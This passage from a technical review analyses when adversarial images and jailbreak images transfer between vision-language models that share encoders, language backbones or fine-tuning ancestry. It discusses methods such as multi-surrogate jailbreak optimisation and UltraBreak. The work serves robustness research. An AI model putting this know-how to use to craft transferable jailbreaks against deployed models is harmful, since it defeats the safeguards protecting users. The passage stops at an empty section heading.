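The stronger attack also supports the claim about identical encoders. One perturbation made on EVA-CLIP changed InstructBLIP's answers in 94.1% of cases and MiniGPT-4's in 89.9%, although the two models have different language backbones. The clean rates were 3.5% and 42.5%, so the effect on MiniGPT-4 is much smaller than it looks. Kim and colleagues report similar success with one perturbation for both LLaVA and LLaVA-1.5, but both models used Vicuna-13B as their backbone in that test, so the result is weaker evidence that a shared encoder alone is enough.

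### From plain CLIP to five victims

Mei and colleagues ran the most direct test of transfer between encoders. They attacked the original CLIP ViT-L/14 and measured the caption scores of five VLMs on the resulting images. The last column gives each VLM's score after an attack on its own encoder, which shows how vulnerable it is when the encoders match.

| Victim | Vision encoder | Budget | Clean score | After attack on CLIP | After attack on own encoder |
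|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 8/255 | 115.5 | 3.7 | same attack |
| OpenFlamingo-9B | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 8/255 | 79.7 | 3.6 | same attack |
| MiniGPT-4 | EVA-CLIP ViT-g/14 | 16/255 | 96.7 | 55.2 | 10.0 (at 8/255) |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | CLIP ViT-L/14, trained further | 16/255 | 132.3 | 124.9 | 9.1 |
| Qwen-VL | OpenCLIP ViT-bigG/14, trained further | 16/255 | 138.5 | 131.2 | 19.3 |

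The two victims that share the surrogate's encoder lost more than 95% of their scores. MiniGPT-4 lost 43%, and mPLUG-Owl2 and Qwen-VL lost 5 to 6%, even though Mei and colleagues doubled the budget for these three. The last column rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that these three are harder to fool. Attacks on their own encoders cut the scores of mPLUG-Owl2 and Qwen-VL by 93% and 86% at the same budget. MiniGPT-4's figure in that column, 10.0, comes from a separate test, apparently on its own encoder, and the paper's text gives it as 13.7. Adversarially fine-tuned versions of CLIP were also far better surrogates against all three.

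The small losses may not be real effects. Mei and colleagues scored clean images on the full dataset but adversarial images on a random sample of 500. Elsewhere in the paper, mPLUG-Owl2's clean score is 139.2 instead of 132.3, a difference of about 7 points, which is about as large as the drops for mPLUG-Owl2 and Qwen-VL.

They then tried the reverse direction on 1,000 images, again with a budget of 16/255:

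| Surrogate | LLaVA-1.5-7B | OpenFlamingo-9B | mPLUG-Owl2 | Qwen-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mPLUG-Owl2's encoder | 114.5 | 84.5 | 9.1 | 131.8 |
| Qwen-VL's encoder | 119.4 | 86.0 | 128.3 | 19.3 |

Each attack worked on its own model and failed on all the others. OpenFlamingo even scored higher than its usual 79.7 on clean images, which again suggests that the choice of images changes these scores by several points. VT-Attack showed the same pattern, so the failure to transfer isn't specific to one objective.

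Mei and colleagues suggest that large encoders develop features specialized for their own VLM. They support this with a two-dimensional plot in which patch vectors from the three encoders form separate clusters. The plot is weak evidence, because rotating all of an encoder's vectors would move its cluster without changing which images the encoder treats as similar or which perturbations disturb it.

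These results fit the claim about identical weights very well, but they fit the wider claim about encoder families poorly. mPLUG-Owl2's encoder started from CLIP ViT-L/14, the same network as the surrogate, yet attacks failed in both directions. MiniGPT-4's encoder, EVA-CLIP, shares no weights with CLIP but was much more vulnerable, possibly because it first learned by predicting CLIP's features. mPLUG-Owl2 may have resisted because its encoder was trained further, but differences in image size or in the connector could also explain the result.

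In a smaller experiment, Mei and colleagues attacked a transformer version of CLIP, then used the images to search for matching captions with two other models. A convolutional version of CLIP, which has the same training recipe, failed to rank a correct caption first for 44.1% of the images. ALBEF, an image-text model from outside the CLIP family, failed for 16.6%. The attack seems to transfer across architectures within a family. But the measure, as they describe it, also counts searches that would have failed on the clean image, so some of the gap may be due to the convolutional CLIP being less accurate on clean images. The result also doesn't necessarily conflict with the failed illusions of 2023, because those had to match a chosen target, while any wrong result counted here.

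### Changing the surrogate

Zhang and colleagues varied the surrogate and kept the victim fixed, which avoids comparing victims that differ in many ways. The victim, LLaVA-1.5-7B, captioned photographs, and the perturbation budget was 8/255. They compared VT-Attack with three other embedding attacks. The attack by Cui and colleagues (2024) pushes the image's features away from the text embedding of its description. Attack-Bard (2023) pushes them away from the features of the clean image. Zhang and colleagues' own attack concentrates on the parts of the image that relate to its caption. The figures are attack success rates in percent.

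| Attack | CLIP ViT-L/14 | CLIP ViT-B/16 | SigLIP | DINOv2-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VT-Attack | 46.0 | 28.4 | 28.4 | 19.2 |
| Cui and colleagues | 41.8 | 28.4 | 19.8 | 16.0 |
| Attack-Bard | 38.4 | 21.0 | 24.6 | 16.4 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 55.4 | 36.6 | 34.2 | 19.6 |

CLIP ViT-L/14, the encoder that LLaVA uses, is the best surrogate for every attack, and DINOv2 is the worst. CLIP ViT-B/16 and SigLIP fall in between, but their order is unclear. The VT-Attack result for ViT-B/16 is probably a copying error, because all seven numbers in that row of the paper are identical to those for the attack by Cui and colleagues. Of the other three attacks, two did better with ViT-B/16 and one with SigLIP. With 1,000 images, chance alone can move a rate near 28% by almost 3 points in either direction. So ViT-B/16, which differs in size from ViT-L/14 but has the same training data and objective, was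 hardly a better surrogate than SigLIP.

Without a success rate for clean captions, it's also unclear how much of each figure the attack caused. The weakest attack in the study, made on CLIP ViT-L/14, scored 17.6% against LLaVA, about the same as every attack from DINOv2. The judging adds some noise too. When four models judged 100 captions, pairs of them agreed about 90% of the time on average.

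The same experiment has a second measure, which does include a clean baseline. Zhang and colleagues used several versions of CLIP to score how well each caption fits the clean image. LLaVA's captions of clean images scored 0.3151. Its captions of images attacked with Attack-Bard scored 0.3060 with CLIP ViT-L/14 as the surrogate, 0.3143 with ViT-B/16, 0.3134 with SigLIP and 0.3164 with DINOv2. Only the surrogate that matches LLaVA's encoder clearly affected the score, and captions of the DINOv2 images scored slightly higher than those of the clean images.

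Attack-Bard is also the fairest of the four for this comparison, because it needs only an image encoder. The others use text embeddings, and DINOv2 has no text encoder, so they can't have run on it in their normal form. A more basic weakness is that Zhang and colleagues didn't test SigLIP or DINOv2 as a surrogate against a VLM that uses the same encoder unmodified. Without that test, we can't tell whether these surrogates failed because they differ from CLIP or because the attacks work poorly on them in general.

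### One surrogate against six victims

In their main experiment, Zhang and colleagues did the opposite and used CLIP ViT-L/14 to attack six open-weight VLMs. The table shows the results for VT-Attack. The third column gives the lowest success rate of any attack in the study on that victim, as a rough substitute for the missing clean rate. The fourth shows how much caption-image similarity fell, and the last two give error rates before and after the attack.

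| Victim | Captions, success rate | Lowest rate of any attack | Fall in caption similarity | Classification errors | Text-reading errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo | 99.8% | 53.4% | 0.126 | 54.0 → 100.0% | 90.0 → 98.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 46.0% | 17.6% | 0.012 | 7.2 → 64.2% | 51.2 → 61.6% |
| InternVL3 | 31.6% | 13.4% | 0.011 | 17.2 → 61.8% | 41.6 → 56.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 31.4% | 19.0% | 0.009 | 9.6 → 47.0% | 19.4 → 55.6% |
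| Kimi-VL | 28.2% | 17.4% | 0.007 | 13.4 → 53.0% | 8.0 → 54.2% |
| BLIP-2 | 27.6% | 17.6% | 0.013 | 28.4 → 82.8% | 88.8 → 91.0% |

On captions, the two victims with CLIP ViT-L/14 were the most vulnerable, as the family claim predicts. InternVL3's encoder descends from CLIP ViT-L/14 through distillation and later training, but InternVL3 was no more vulnerable than Qwen2.5-VL, whose encoder Alibaba trained from scratch.

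OpenFlamingo's result overstates the effect of sharing an encoder because the model is fragile in general. A whole-model attack on BLIP-2, which has a different encoder, succeeded against OpenFlamingo 59.4% of the time, and OpenFlamingo misclassified more than half of the clean test images. The six victims also differ in their language backbones, connectors, age and quality, so no comparison between them isolates the encoder's effect.

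**Classification.** On CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten categories, attacks on CLIP by contrast transferred to other encoders quite often. VT-Attack added 57 points to LLaVA's error rate, but it also added 54 to BLIP-2's, 45 to InternVL3's, 40 to Kimi-VL's and 37 to Qwen2.5-VL's. These are probably plain error rates, since clean images would score close to zero if only changes from right to wrong counted. The weakest attack added only 9 to 14 points on these five models, so an arbitrary disturbance to the image isn't enough to explain the increase. One possible reason for the transfer is that CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide, which leaves a model little other detail to use.

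**Reading text in images.** The error rates in the last column rise even more for Kimi-VL and Qwen2.5-VL, but probably not because the attacks transfer better to them. All eight attacks in the study, weak or strong, gave Kimi-VL an error rate between 51% and 56%, against 8% on clean images, and Qwen2.5-VL shows the same jump. Since attack strength hardly mattered, most of the errors probably come from something common to all the altered images. Image size is a likely candidate. The attacks work at the surrogate's input size, and shrinking a photograph to a few hundred pixels can make the words in it unreadable. Models that accept large images, such as Kimi-VL and Qwen2.5-VL, would lose the most.

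### Why LLaVA did better than OpenFlamingo

LLaVA-1.5 and OpenFlamingo both use a frozen CLIP ViT-L/14, yet VT-Attack succeeded on 46.0% of LLaVA's captions and 99.8% of OpenFlamingo's. Caption similarity fell by 0.126 for OpenFlamingo but only 0.012 for LLaVA, slightly less than for BLIP-2, which has a different encoder.

OpenFlamingo's fragility can't be the whole explanation, because LLaVA is also fragile under other conditions. When Mei and colleagues ran VT-Attack with half the budget, LLaVA-1.5-7B's caption score fell from 115.5 to 12.2. They used 1,000 optimization steps and Zhang and colleagues used 100, but this difference probably matters little, because Mei and colleagues' own attack needed only 10 steps to cut performance by 84%.

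The encoder version is a more promising explanation for the conflict between the two studies. OpenFlamingo uses the 224-pixel CLIP ViT-L/14, while the LLaVA-1.5 release that Zhang and colleagues tested uses the 336-pixel one. Zhang and colleagues don't give the input size of their CLIP ViT-L/14 surrogate. If it was the 224-pixel version, it matched OpenFlamingo's encoder exactly, but LLaVA would have had to enlarge each image. Mei and colleagues' patch count suggests that their surrogate was the 224-pixel version. If they also ran LLaVA with that encoder, their surrogate and victim matched exactly, and the two studies no longer conflict.

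When Kim and colleagues saved their adversarial images as high-quality JPEG files, the success rate against LLaVA-1.5 fell from 96.1% to 49.3%, even though the perturbation came from LLaVA-1.5's own encoder. Enlarging an image by half could plausibly weaken a perturbation to a similar degree.

Results from the same study suggest a competing explanation, that the 336-pixel model may be harder to attack in this way even without a mismatch. Kim and colleagues made separate perturbations for the 224-pixel and 336-pixel encoders, so each model was attacked with perturbations made for its exact encoder. The attack on the final embedding succeeded 67.9% of the time against a LLaVA with the 224-pixel version and 26.9% against LLaVA-1.5 with the 336-pixel version, although the two models also have different backbones. Attacking LLaVA-1.5 with perturbations made on each version of CLIP, with everything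 else fixed, would separate the two explanations. If the mismatch is responsible, the 46.0% in the surrogate comparison understates how often an attack made on an exact copy of the encoder would succeed.

### Which parts of an image matter to each model

Zhang and colleagues attribute poor transfer to models relying on different parts of an image. For example, an attack on CLIP may use its perturbation budget on the background while the victim model bases its caption on a face. They compared the most important patches for LLaVA and CLIP ViT-L/14, and for several other pairs of models. Chance alone would give an overlap between patches of about 0.11.

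| Maps compared | Overlap of top 20% | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| SigLIP and CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.156 | 0.157 |
| SigLIP and CLIP ViT-B/16 | 0.095 | −0.067 |
| LLaVA and CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.112 | 0.032 |
| LLaVA and CLIP ViT-B/16 | 0.109 | 0.024 |
| SigLIP and text-based map | 0.164 | 0.206 |
| LLaVA and text-based map | 0.223 | 0.325 |

The text-based map comes from Grad-ECLIP, a method that uses CLIP to find the patches that contribute most to the match between an image and its description. This map agrees with LLaVA better than either encoder's attention map does, though the overlap is still low.

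Low overlap between attention maps may well make transfer harder, but it doesn't explain why some surrogates work better than others. LLaVA's attention map overlaps equally little with the maps of CLIP ViT-L/14 and ViT-B/16, but ViT-L/14 is a much better surrogate against it. Attention also shows where a network takes information from, which isn't the same as where a small change to the pixels would have the largest effect.

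Two further tests support this explanation. Hiding the patches that the text-based map ranks highest removed more of the important words from captions than hiding the same number of patches at random. And when Zhang and colleagues shifted more of their attack's budget to those regions, its success rate rose from 48.8% to 55.4% on LLaVA, from 31.2% to 39.0% on Qwen2.5-VL and from 35.4% to 41.2% on InternVL3. Larger changes to individual pixels may account for part of this gain, because the method fixes only the average budget at 8/255 and lets some pixels exceed it. The gain was about as large on LLaVA as on the two victims with other encoders, so targeting these regions seems to strengthen the attack in general without closing the gap between encoders.

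## Shared encoders and language backbones in whole-model attacks

Embedding attacks are far more likely to succeed when the surrogate has an exact copy of the victim's encoder, but jailbreak images from whole-model attacks don't follow this pattern. Schaeffer and colleagues made such images on 30 VLMs and found that they didn't transfer to other models, even when the victim had the surrogate's encoder or language backbone. The only exception was partial transfer between models that had started from the same weights in all three parts, and one change to the training procedure was enough to prevent it.

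### Models that differ in one part at a time

Released VLMs usually differ in many ways at once, so comparing them can't show which difference matters. Most of the models Schaeffer and colleagues used come from the Prismatic suite, which avoids much of this problem. In *Prismatic VLMs*, Karamcheti, Nair and colleagues (2024) built the suite to learn which design choices make a VLM more accurate. They reproduced LLaVA-1.5, then changed one choice at a time, such as the encoder, the backbone or the training data, while keeping the random starting values and the order of the training examples fixed. Schaeffer and colleagues used the same code to build 18 more VLMs, joining each of six newer backbones to CLIP, to SigLIP, and to SigLIP and DINOv2 together.

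The encoders in the suite are frozen. Karamcheti and colleagues tried training the encoder along with the rest, but the resulting VLMs were much worse, especially at locating objects. Schaeffer and colleagues also mention training only the connector and the backbone. Two Prismatic models with CLIP therefore have exactly the same encoder weights. Some models in the suite pad images to a square and others stretch them, but the attack images were already square, so the encoders should have received the same input too.

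Models that share a language backbone are less closely related than models that share a vision encoder. VLM training changes the backbone's weights, so two models built on Llama 2 7B have backbones that started out identical but were then trained separately.

The conference version of the study names all 30 models that Schaeffer and colleagues attacked. Of these, 28 fit into a grid, in which each number is a count of models:

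| Language backbone | CLIP | SigLIP | SigLIP + DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 1 | – | – |
| Vicuna 13B | 1 | – | – |
| Llama 2 7B | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Llama 2 Chat 7B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Llama 3 Instruct 8B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mistral Instruct 7B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemma Instruct 2B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemma Instruct 7B | 1 | 1 | – |

The other two, DeepSeek-VL and Qwen-VL-Chat, are not part of the suite. Where a cell has two models, their names suggest that one had the same data and training budget as LLaVA-1.5 and the other had more.

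Testing each model's image on the other 29 models gives 870 surrogate-victim pairs. Judging by the models' names, 238 pairs share an encoder, 86 share a language backbone, and 12 share both. A design like this should reveal any strong effect of either component on transfer.

### Attacks on one model and on eight

Each jailbreak image had to work for any harmful request. Schaeffer and colleagues started each image from either random noise or a photograph, and they tried three collections of harmful prompts and replies. Claude 3 Opus rated the replies from 1 (safe) to 5 (harmful and useful), and the researchers rescaled these ratings to 0–100%. A score of 87.5% therefore means an average rating of 4.5, not that the model complied with 87.5% of requests. They had also tried two classifiers built for this kind of judging, but these often disagreed with the researchers' own reading of the replies.

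Every image jailbroke the model it was optimized on within 500 steps, even if the backbone had had safety training, but none transferred to any other model. The starting image and the choice of prompts made no difference. The failures include the 12 combinations with the same encoder and original backbone, which apparently differ only in how much training the VLM had and on what data.

This rules out a large effect of either part, but not a small one. Schaeffer and colleagues report that scores vary by about 10 points even without an adversarial image. They show the results as scatter plots and don't compare the averages for matched and unmatched pairs, so they could have missed an advantage of a few points. The plots would clearly show an effect as large as the one in embedding attacks, where a matching encoder cut some victims' caption scores by more than 95%.

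Attacking several surrogates at once often improves transfer between image classifiers, so Schaeffer and colleagues also optimized single images against three groups of eight VLMs. Each image worked on all eight models in its group, even with prompts not used in the optimization, but on no model outside the group. Surprisingly, optimizing an image against eight models took about as many steps as optimizing one against a single model.

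Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that images simply give the optimizer too much freedom. A text attack that chooses 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 160,000 has about $10^{104}$ options. A colour image of 512 × 512 pixels has

$$256^{512\times 512\times 3}\approx 10^{1{,}900{,}000}.$$

With that many images available, the optimizer can find one that exploits the peculiarities of eight models but doesn't work on VLMs in general. A newer experiment in *Jailbreak Connectivity* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) is consistent with this. It made two jailbreak images for Qwen3-VL-8B and tested images between them. Along a straight line, 12 of 21 sampled images worked, while along an optimized curve, all 21 did. So even one model can have a continuous range of jailbreak images, and the usual objective does not favour those that would also work on other models.

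The number of possible images can't be the whole explanation, though, because adversarial images for classifiers often transfer and come from similarly large spaces, even if they usually have to stay within a perturbation budget.

### Models with the same starting weights

Schaeffer and colleagues next looked for cases in which transfer should be easier. Their reference model combined CLIP ViT-L/14, Vicuna 7B and a randomly initialized connector, and trained for one epoch, or one pass over the data, on LLaVA-1.5's instruction examples. Eight other models started from the same weights in all three parts and changed one aspect of training each. An image made on the reference model had these effects:

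| Change in the victim's training | Score without the attack | Score on the victim | Score on the surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One or two extra datasets (3 models) | about 15% | 40–60% | about 87.5% |
| Two training stages instead of one | – | no transfer | jailbroken |
| Three epochs instead of one | about 30% | about 40% | about 87.5% |

In victims trained on extra data, the increase was between a third and three-fifths of that seen on the surrogate. This is the clearest transfer from a single surrogate in the study, but it is still partial, even though the models shared an encoder, an initial backbone and connector, and much of their training data.

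Longer training on the same data weakened the effect. Models trained for 1.25 and 1.5 epochs responded most like the surrogate, followed by the two-epoch model and then the three-epoch model. After three epochs, only about a sixth of the increase remained. This was 10 points, no more than the variation Schaeffer and colleagues see without any attack.

They then treated each of these nine models as the victim and made images by attacking one, two or all eight of the others. Transfer improved as the group grew, and with eight surrogates the victims' scores came close to the maximum. The earlier groups of different VLMs also had eight members and failed completely, so the number of surrogates can't explain the success. Success depended on how closely the surrogates resembled the victim, although Schaeffer and colleagues say they have no precise definition of "highly similar".

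Some of these victims were especially easy to attack. For example, the surrogates for the 1.5-epoch model included versions with less training and versions with more, so the victim lay between models that the image already fooled. The attack also worked on the three-epoch model, which did not lie between surrogates in this way. But few attackers will have eight models so closely related to the one they want to attack.

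The two-stage model was the one exception. Even an image that worked on all eight of the others had no effect on it.

### Why the two-stage result points to the connector

The two-stage model follows LLaVA-1.5's original procedure, which trains the connector alone before training it jointly with the backbone. Karamcheti and colleagues found that skipping the first stage reduced computation by 20 to 25% and slightly improved the results, so most Prismatic models use only joint training.

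With $f$ for the encoder, $g$ for the connector and $h$ for the backbone, the two procedures change the weights as follows:

$$\text{one stage: } (f,g_0,h_0)\to(f,g_1,h_1)$$

$$\text{two stages: } (f,g_0,h_0)\to(f,g_0',h_0)\to(f,g_2,h_2)$$

The encoder $f$ never changes, so both models compute identical features for the jailbreak image, and whatever stops the attack must come after the encoder. Both backbones also start joint training with the same weights, $h_0$, so the models differ at that point only in their connectors, $g_0$ and $g_0'$. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the way image features enter the language model plays a critical role in transfer.

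A different starting point could matter because many combinations of connector and backbone can describe images equally well, and training probably settles on one close to where it began. Either model describes ordinary photographs sensibly, but a jailbreak image may depend on the exact visual tokens that one connector produces.

The comparison has two weaknesses. First, the two-stage model's training included 558,000 captions that the one-stage model's did not. Extra data alone didn't prevent transfer in the other experiment, but that data trained the connector and backbone together. Second, each backbone adapts to its connector during joint training, so $h_1$ and $h_2$ differ by the end. The result shows that the failure arises after the encoder but can't separate the connector's contribution from the backbone's. Training a second one-stage model from a different random connector would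 at least remove the extra captions from the comparison.

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) provide further evidence that the connector hinders transfer in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*. They took the visual tokens that a connector produced for an image and optimized them directly against the language backbone, rather than optimizing the image's pixels. The resulting jailbreaks transferred to other VLMs. This suggests that different backbones respond similarly to the same visual tokens, and that jailbreak images fail to transfer because each connector turns the image into different tokens. However, the optimized tokens may be ones that no real image could produce, and an attacker who can only submit images cannot insert them into someone else's model.

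### Text attacks and the language backbone

Gupta and colleagues also attacked Prismatic models through text. They optimized a short suffix, added to the end of a harmful request, on two surrogate VLMs at a time and tried it on 14 others. The suffixes transferred very unevenly, and a single suffix could succeed on every request with one victim and on none with another. Transfer seemed stronger when the victim had the same language backbone as the surrogates, while a shared vision encoder made little or no difference.

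A backbone effect makes sense for text, which never passes through the connector. Two VLMs built on the same language model share a vocabulary and started with the same vector for each token, so a suffix enters both in nearly the same form. Even when the backbones are identical, an image reaches each one only after a separately trained connector has converted it.

The evidence for a backbone effect is thin. Gupta and colleagues report only "some indication" of one, based on colour-coded scatter plots without a statistical test. Their finding about encoders is even weaker evidence on shared vision, because the VLMs received no images in this experiment. An encoder could have influenced the results only indirectly, through its effect on the backbone during VLM training.

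Both studies used the same suite of Prismatic VLMs, so their results for text and images can still be compared. With the same kind of objective, to make a harmful reply likely, attacks transfer between these models when the attacker changes the text but not when the attacker changes the image. A shared backbone may therefore help predict transfer for text attacks, but Schaeffer and colleagues' results give no sign that it does for images.

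### Early-fusion models

Chameleon, Meta's model with an image tokenizer, has no connector of the usual kind, because one network processes image codes and text together. Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, tested whether jailbreak images transfer any better from such a model. They optimized one image or one text suffix on ten prompts, then tried it on 80 new ones. The table shows the percentage of prompts that led to an unsafe reply, with the better of their two image methods:

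| Attack made on Chameleon-7B | Chameleon-7B | Chameleon-30B | LLaVA-1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5% | 0.0% | 8.8% |
| Image | 72.5% | 0.0% | 10.0% |
| Text suffix | 50.0% | 6.3% | 41.3% |

The image had no effect on Chameleon-30B. On LLaVA-1.6, which had a Llama 3 backbone in this test, the increase from 8.8% to 10.0% was one extra prompt out of 80. The text suffix was less effective than the image on the original model but transferred far better to LLaVA.

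The 72.5% score makes the image's failure to transfer look more dramatic than it was. A tokenizer's choice of codes has no gradient, so Rando and colleagues trained small networks to approximate it, and they measured this score using the approximation. In a related test with one image per prompt, restoring the real tokenizer reduced the score for images made by this method from 70.0% to zero on Chameleon-7B itself. If an image no longer works on its own surrogate, its failure on another model is not evidence about how the two models are related.

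Their other method gives a fairer test. Its images still succeeded on 47.5% of prompts with Chameleon-7B's real tokenizer, but on 0% with Chameleon-30B and 10.0% with LLaVA-1.6. The two Chameleon models probably use the same tokenizer, in which case sharing it wasn't enough for transfer. But Chameleon-30B is also unusually hard to attack. It refused 98.8% of the harmful requests when there was no attack, and the best text suffix succeeded on only 6.3%.

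### Why a shared encoder helps embedding attacks

An untargeted embedding attack succeeds if the victim model gives any wrong description, whereas a jailbreak has to elicit one particular kind of reply to many different requests.

A small example shows how a shared encoder can be enough for the first goal and not for the second. Suppose two VLMs have the same encoder, with only two features, and backbones that comply with harmful requests when the visual tokens move far enough in the direction $(1,0)$. The surrogate's connector passes the features on unchanged, and the victim's rotates them by a quarter turn:

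$$W_S=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_V=\begin{pmatrix}0&-1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

An attacker who changes the features by $\Delta=(10,0)$ gets

$$W_S\,\Delta=(10,0),\qquad W_V\,\Delta=(0,10).$$

Both backbones receive a change of size 10, which may well spoil both models' descriptions of the picture, but only the surrogate moves towards complying. Real connectors and backbones are far more complicated, but the example matches the two-stage result, in which identical features led to a jailbreak in one model but not the other.

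Targeted embedding attacks also aim for a specific result, but their target is usually the features of a real image. The victim's connector and backbone have been trained to describe features like these, so if the victim shares the surrogate's encoder, it should describe an image with truck-like features as a truck. The features of a jailbreak image may resemble nothing in the victim's training data, in which case there is no reason to expect the victim to respond to them as the surrogate does.

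This explanation fits the evidence, but the studies also differ in other ways. The embedding attacks used small perturbations of individual photographs, while Schaeffer and colleagues used unrestricted images that had to work for every prompt. Gupta and colleagues list three features of studies that did find transfer between VLMs: images with a visible meaning, general toxicity as the goal instead of compliance with a request, and a separate image for each target. They don't know which of these matters most. Running an embedding attack on the Prismatic models would test the explanation more directly, because it would change the objective and keep the models the same.

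### Disputes and newer attacks

Niu and colleagues (2024) reported earlier that jailbreak images made on versions of MiniGPT-4 transferred to LLaVA, InstructBLIP and other VLMs, but their evidence seems weak. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the study counted any reply as a success unless it began with one of a list of refusal phrases, so even nonsense could count. The study also gave no success rate without the attack. When Schaeffer and colleagues sent LLaVA the prompt from a published example without any image, the reply was nearly identical to the published one.

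Their negative result has limits too. They used a single optimizer, Adam, and didn't randomly shift, rotate or resize the image during optimization, which is known to improve transfer between image classifiers. They say a different method might have led to very different findings, and they don't claim transferable jailbreak images are impossible.

*Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Li and colleagues, published February 2026) suggests that the attack method does affect transfer. Cui, Li and colleagues agree that earlier gradient-based jailbreaks transfer poorly, but they attribute this to overfitting, because the usual objective rewards the exact wording of a reply on one surrogate. Their method, UltraBreak, rewards replies with a similar meaning, applies random transformations to the image and favours smooth patterns over fine pixel detail.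 They tested it on six open-weight VLMs, including Qwen2.5-VL, Kimi-VL and GLM-4.1V, and on three commercial models. They report strong transfer from a single surrogate, which Schaeffer and colleagues never achieved between unrelated models.

UltraBreak therefore challenges the view that jailbreak images hardly ever transfer, but it doesn't provide new evidence that a shared encoder or backbone predicts transfer. Cui and colleagues chose most of their victim models from separate families, so their results suggest that transfer doesn't require either component to be shared. They didn't vary the encoder and backbone separately, so sharing one might still have helped.

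UltraBreak images may also work because the victim model recognizes what they show. The method encourages recognizable structures, such as letters and shapes, on a blank background. If the victim is responding to those shapes, the image is closer to a written message than to a perturbation that exploits an encoder's hidden features. Any VLM with good enough vision might then be vulnerable, whatever encoder and language backbone it uses.

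In October 2026, *Jailbreak Connectivity* still listed poor transfer between models as one of the main limitations of existing attacks. Its method beats an older attack, which places harmful instructions in the image as text, by 25 percentage points on GPT-5.6 and 27 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. But the method guides its optimization with small classifiers trained on each victim's responses to earlier jailbreak images, so these gains aren't evidence of transfer to a model the attacker never queried.

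The Prismatic models are also dated, which is another reason for caution. They have at most 13 billion parameters and use backbones from 2023 and 2024. Many recent VLMs, such as Qwen3-VL, train their encoders further, so two that started from the same public encoder have less in common than two Prismatic models with the same CLIP. There is therefore little reason to expect a shared origin to predict jailbreak transfer better in these newer models, but the Prismatic experiments can't rule it out.

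## Fine-tuning from a common checkpoint

Developers often make a new model by fine-tuning a released one, because that costs far less than training from scratch. If the released model's weaknesses remain after fine-tuning, an attacker can download it, make an adversarial image with it and use that image against private models derived from it. Shared starting weights don't guarantee transfer. Schaeffer and colleagues found only partial transfer between most of their closely related VLMs, and none to the one with an extra training stage.

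### What a claim of descent should specify

Let $\theta_f$, $\theta_g$ and $\theta_h$ be the weights of a VLM's encoder, connector and backbone. Fine-tuning changes them by $\Delta_f$, $\Delta_g$ and $\Delta_h$, and freezing a part sets its change to zero. A precise description of how one model descends from another must include which parts were trained further, for how long, and on what objective. "Fine-tuned from Qwen2-VL" specifies none of these. Some developers also use LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources because it freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them.

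The direction of the attack matters too. An attacker usually has the public parent and wants to fool a private child, but some experiments test transfer from child to parent or between two children of the same parent.

A simple approximation shows why the amount of training alone can't predict the outcome. Let $m(x,\theta)$ be the margin by which an attack succeeds, for example the lead of the attacker's chosen reply over the most likely alternative. After a small change $\Delta$ in the weights,

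$$m(x+\delta,\;\theta+\Delta)\;\approx\; m(x+\delta,\;\theta)+\nabla_\theta m\cdot\Delta .$$

The attack survives as long as the right-hand side stays positive. That depends on the attack's original margin, how far the weights moved, and whether they moved in a direction that weakens the attack. An attack could therefore survive long training on an unrelated task but fail after brief training aimed at perturbed images.

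### Image classifiers built on public backbones

The largest experiment on model descent used image classifiers. In *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) started from 21 public backbones, which were image networks pretrained without labels. They turned these into 352 classifiers across four datasets, training all the weights in some and only the new classification layers (one or three) in others. They then tested each classifier on adversarial images made by attacking the others from the same backbone, in about 20,000 comparisons. There are fewer than 6,000 such pairs of classifiers, so the total probably counts several attacks per pair.

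Attacks made on a sibling worked almost as well as attacks made with full access to the victim when only the victim's new layers had been trained. This is expected, because such a victim contains an exact copy of the backbone. When all the victim's weights had been trained, these attacks were much weaker, and it hardly mattered how closely the sibling's training resembled the victim's.

Arakelyan and colleagues also ran an untargeted embedding attack on the public backbone alone, without a classifier. On average, it beat almost all the attacks made on siblings and nearly matched an attack with full access to the victim, even when all the victim's weights had been fine-tuned. It also did at least as well on average as attacks made on a sibling whose training differed from the victim's only in batch size.

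However, the study did not test attacks between models with different backbones. Even the batch-size test used one backbone for both models. The results therefore show that attacks transfer well between models that share a backbone, but not that they transfer better than attacks between models that don't. Adversarial images made on one classifier often fool others that share none of its weights, especially if they learned the same task. The missing comparison would have been easy to run because the collection includes several ResNet-50 networks pretrained by different methods. An attack made on one of these networks could have been tried on classifiers built from another.

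The comparison with attackers who don't know the backbone is also weak. Arakelyan and colleagues gave their attack, which works by querying the victim, only 10 queries per image, although they say such attacks usually use between 1,000 and 100,000.

Some of the success rates also look inflated. The five backbones pretrained to colour black-and-white photographs averaged 88–90% on CIFAR-10 and 98–99% on CIFAR-100, roughly the error rates of random guessing among 10 and 100 categories. The study counts every wrong answer as a success, so a classifier that never learned its task would appear highly vulnerable to the attack. The other 16 backbones averaged 48–63% on CIFAR-10 and 64–85% on CIFAR-100, but these figures also include any errors on clean images.

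Work on other kinds of models makes it plausible that shared ancestry improves transfer. Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *One Leak Away*, included the missing control for text-only language models and found that jailbreak prompts made on a model's pretrained source transferred better than prompts made on unrelated models. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) also reports a strong effect of shared pretraining. Neither result shows how large the advantage was among Arakelyan and colleagues' classifiers.

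### From a base VLM to its fine-tuned versions

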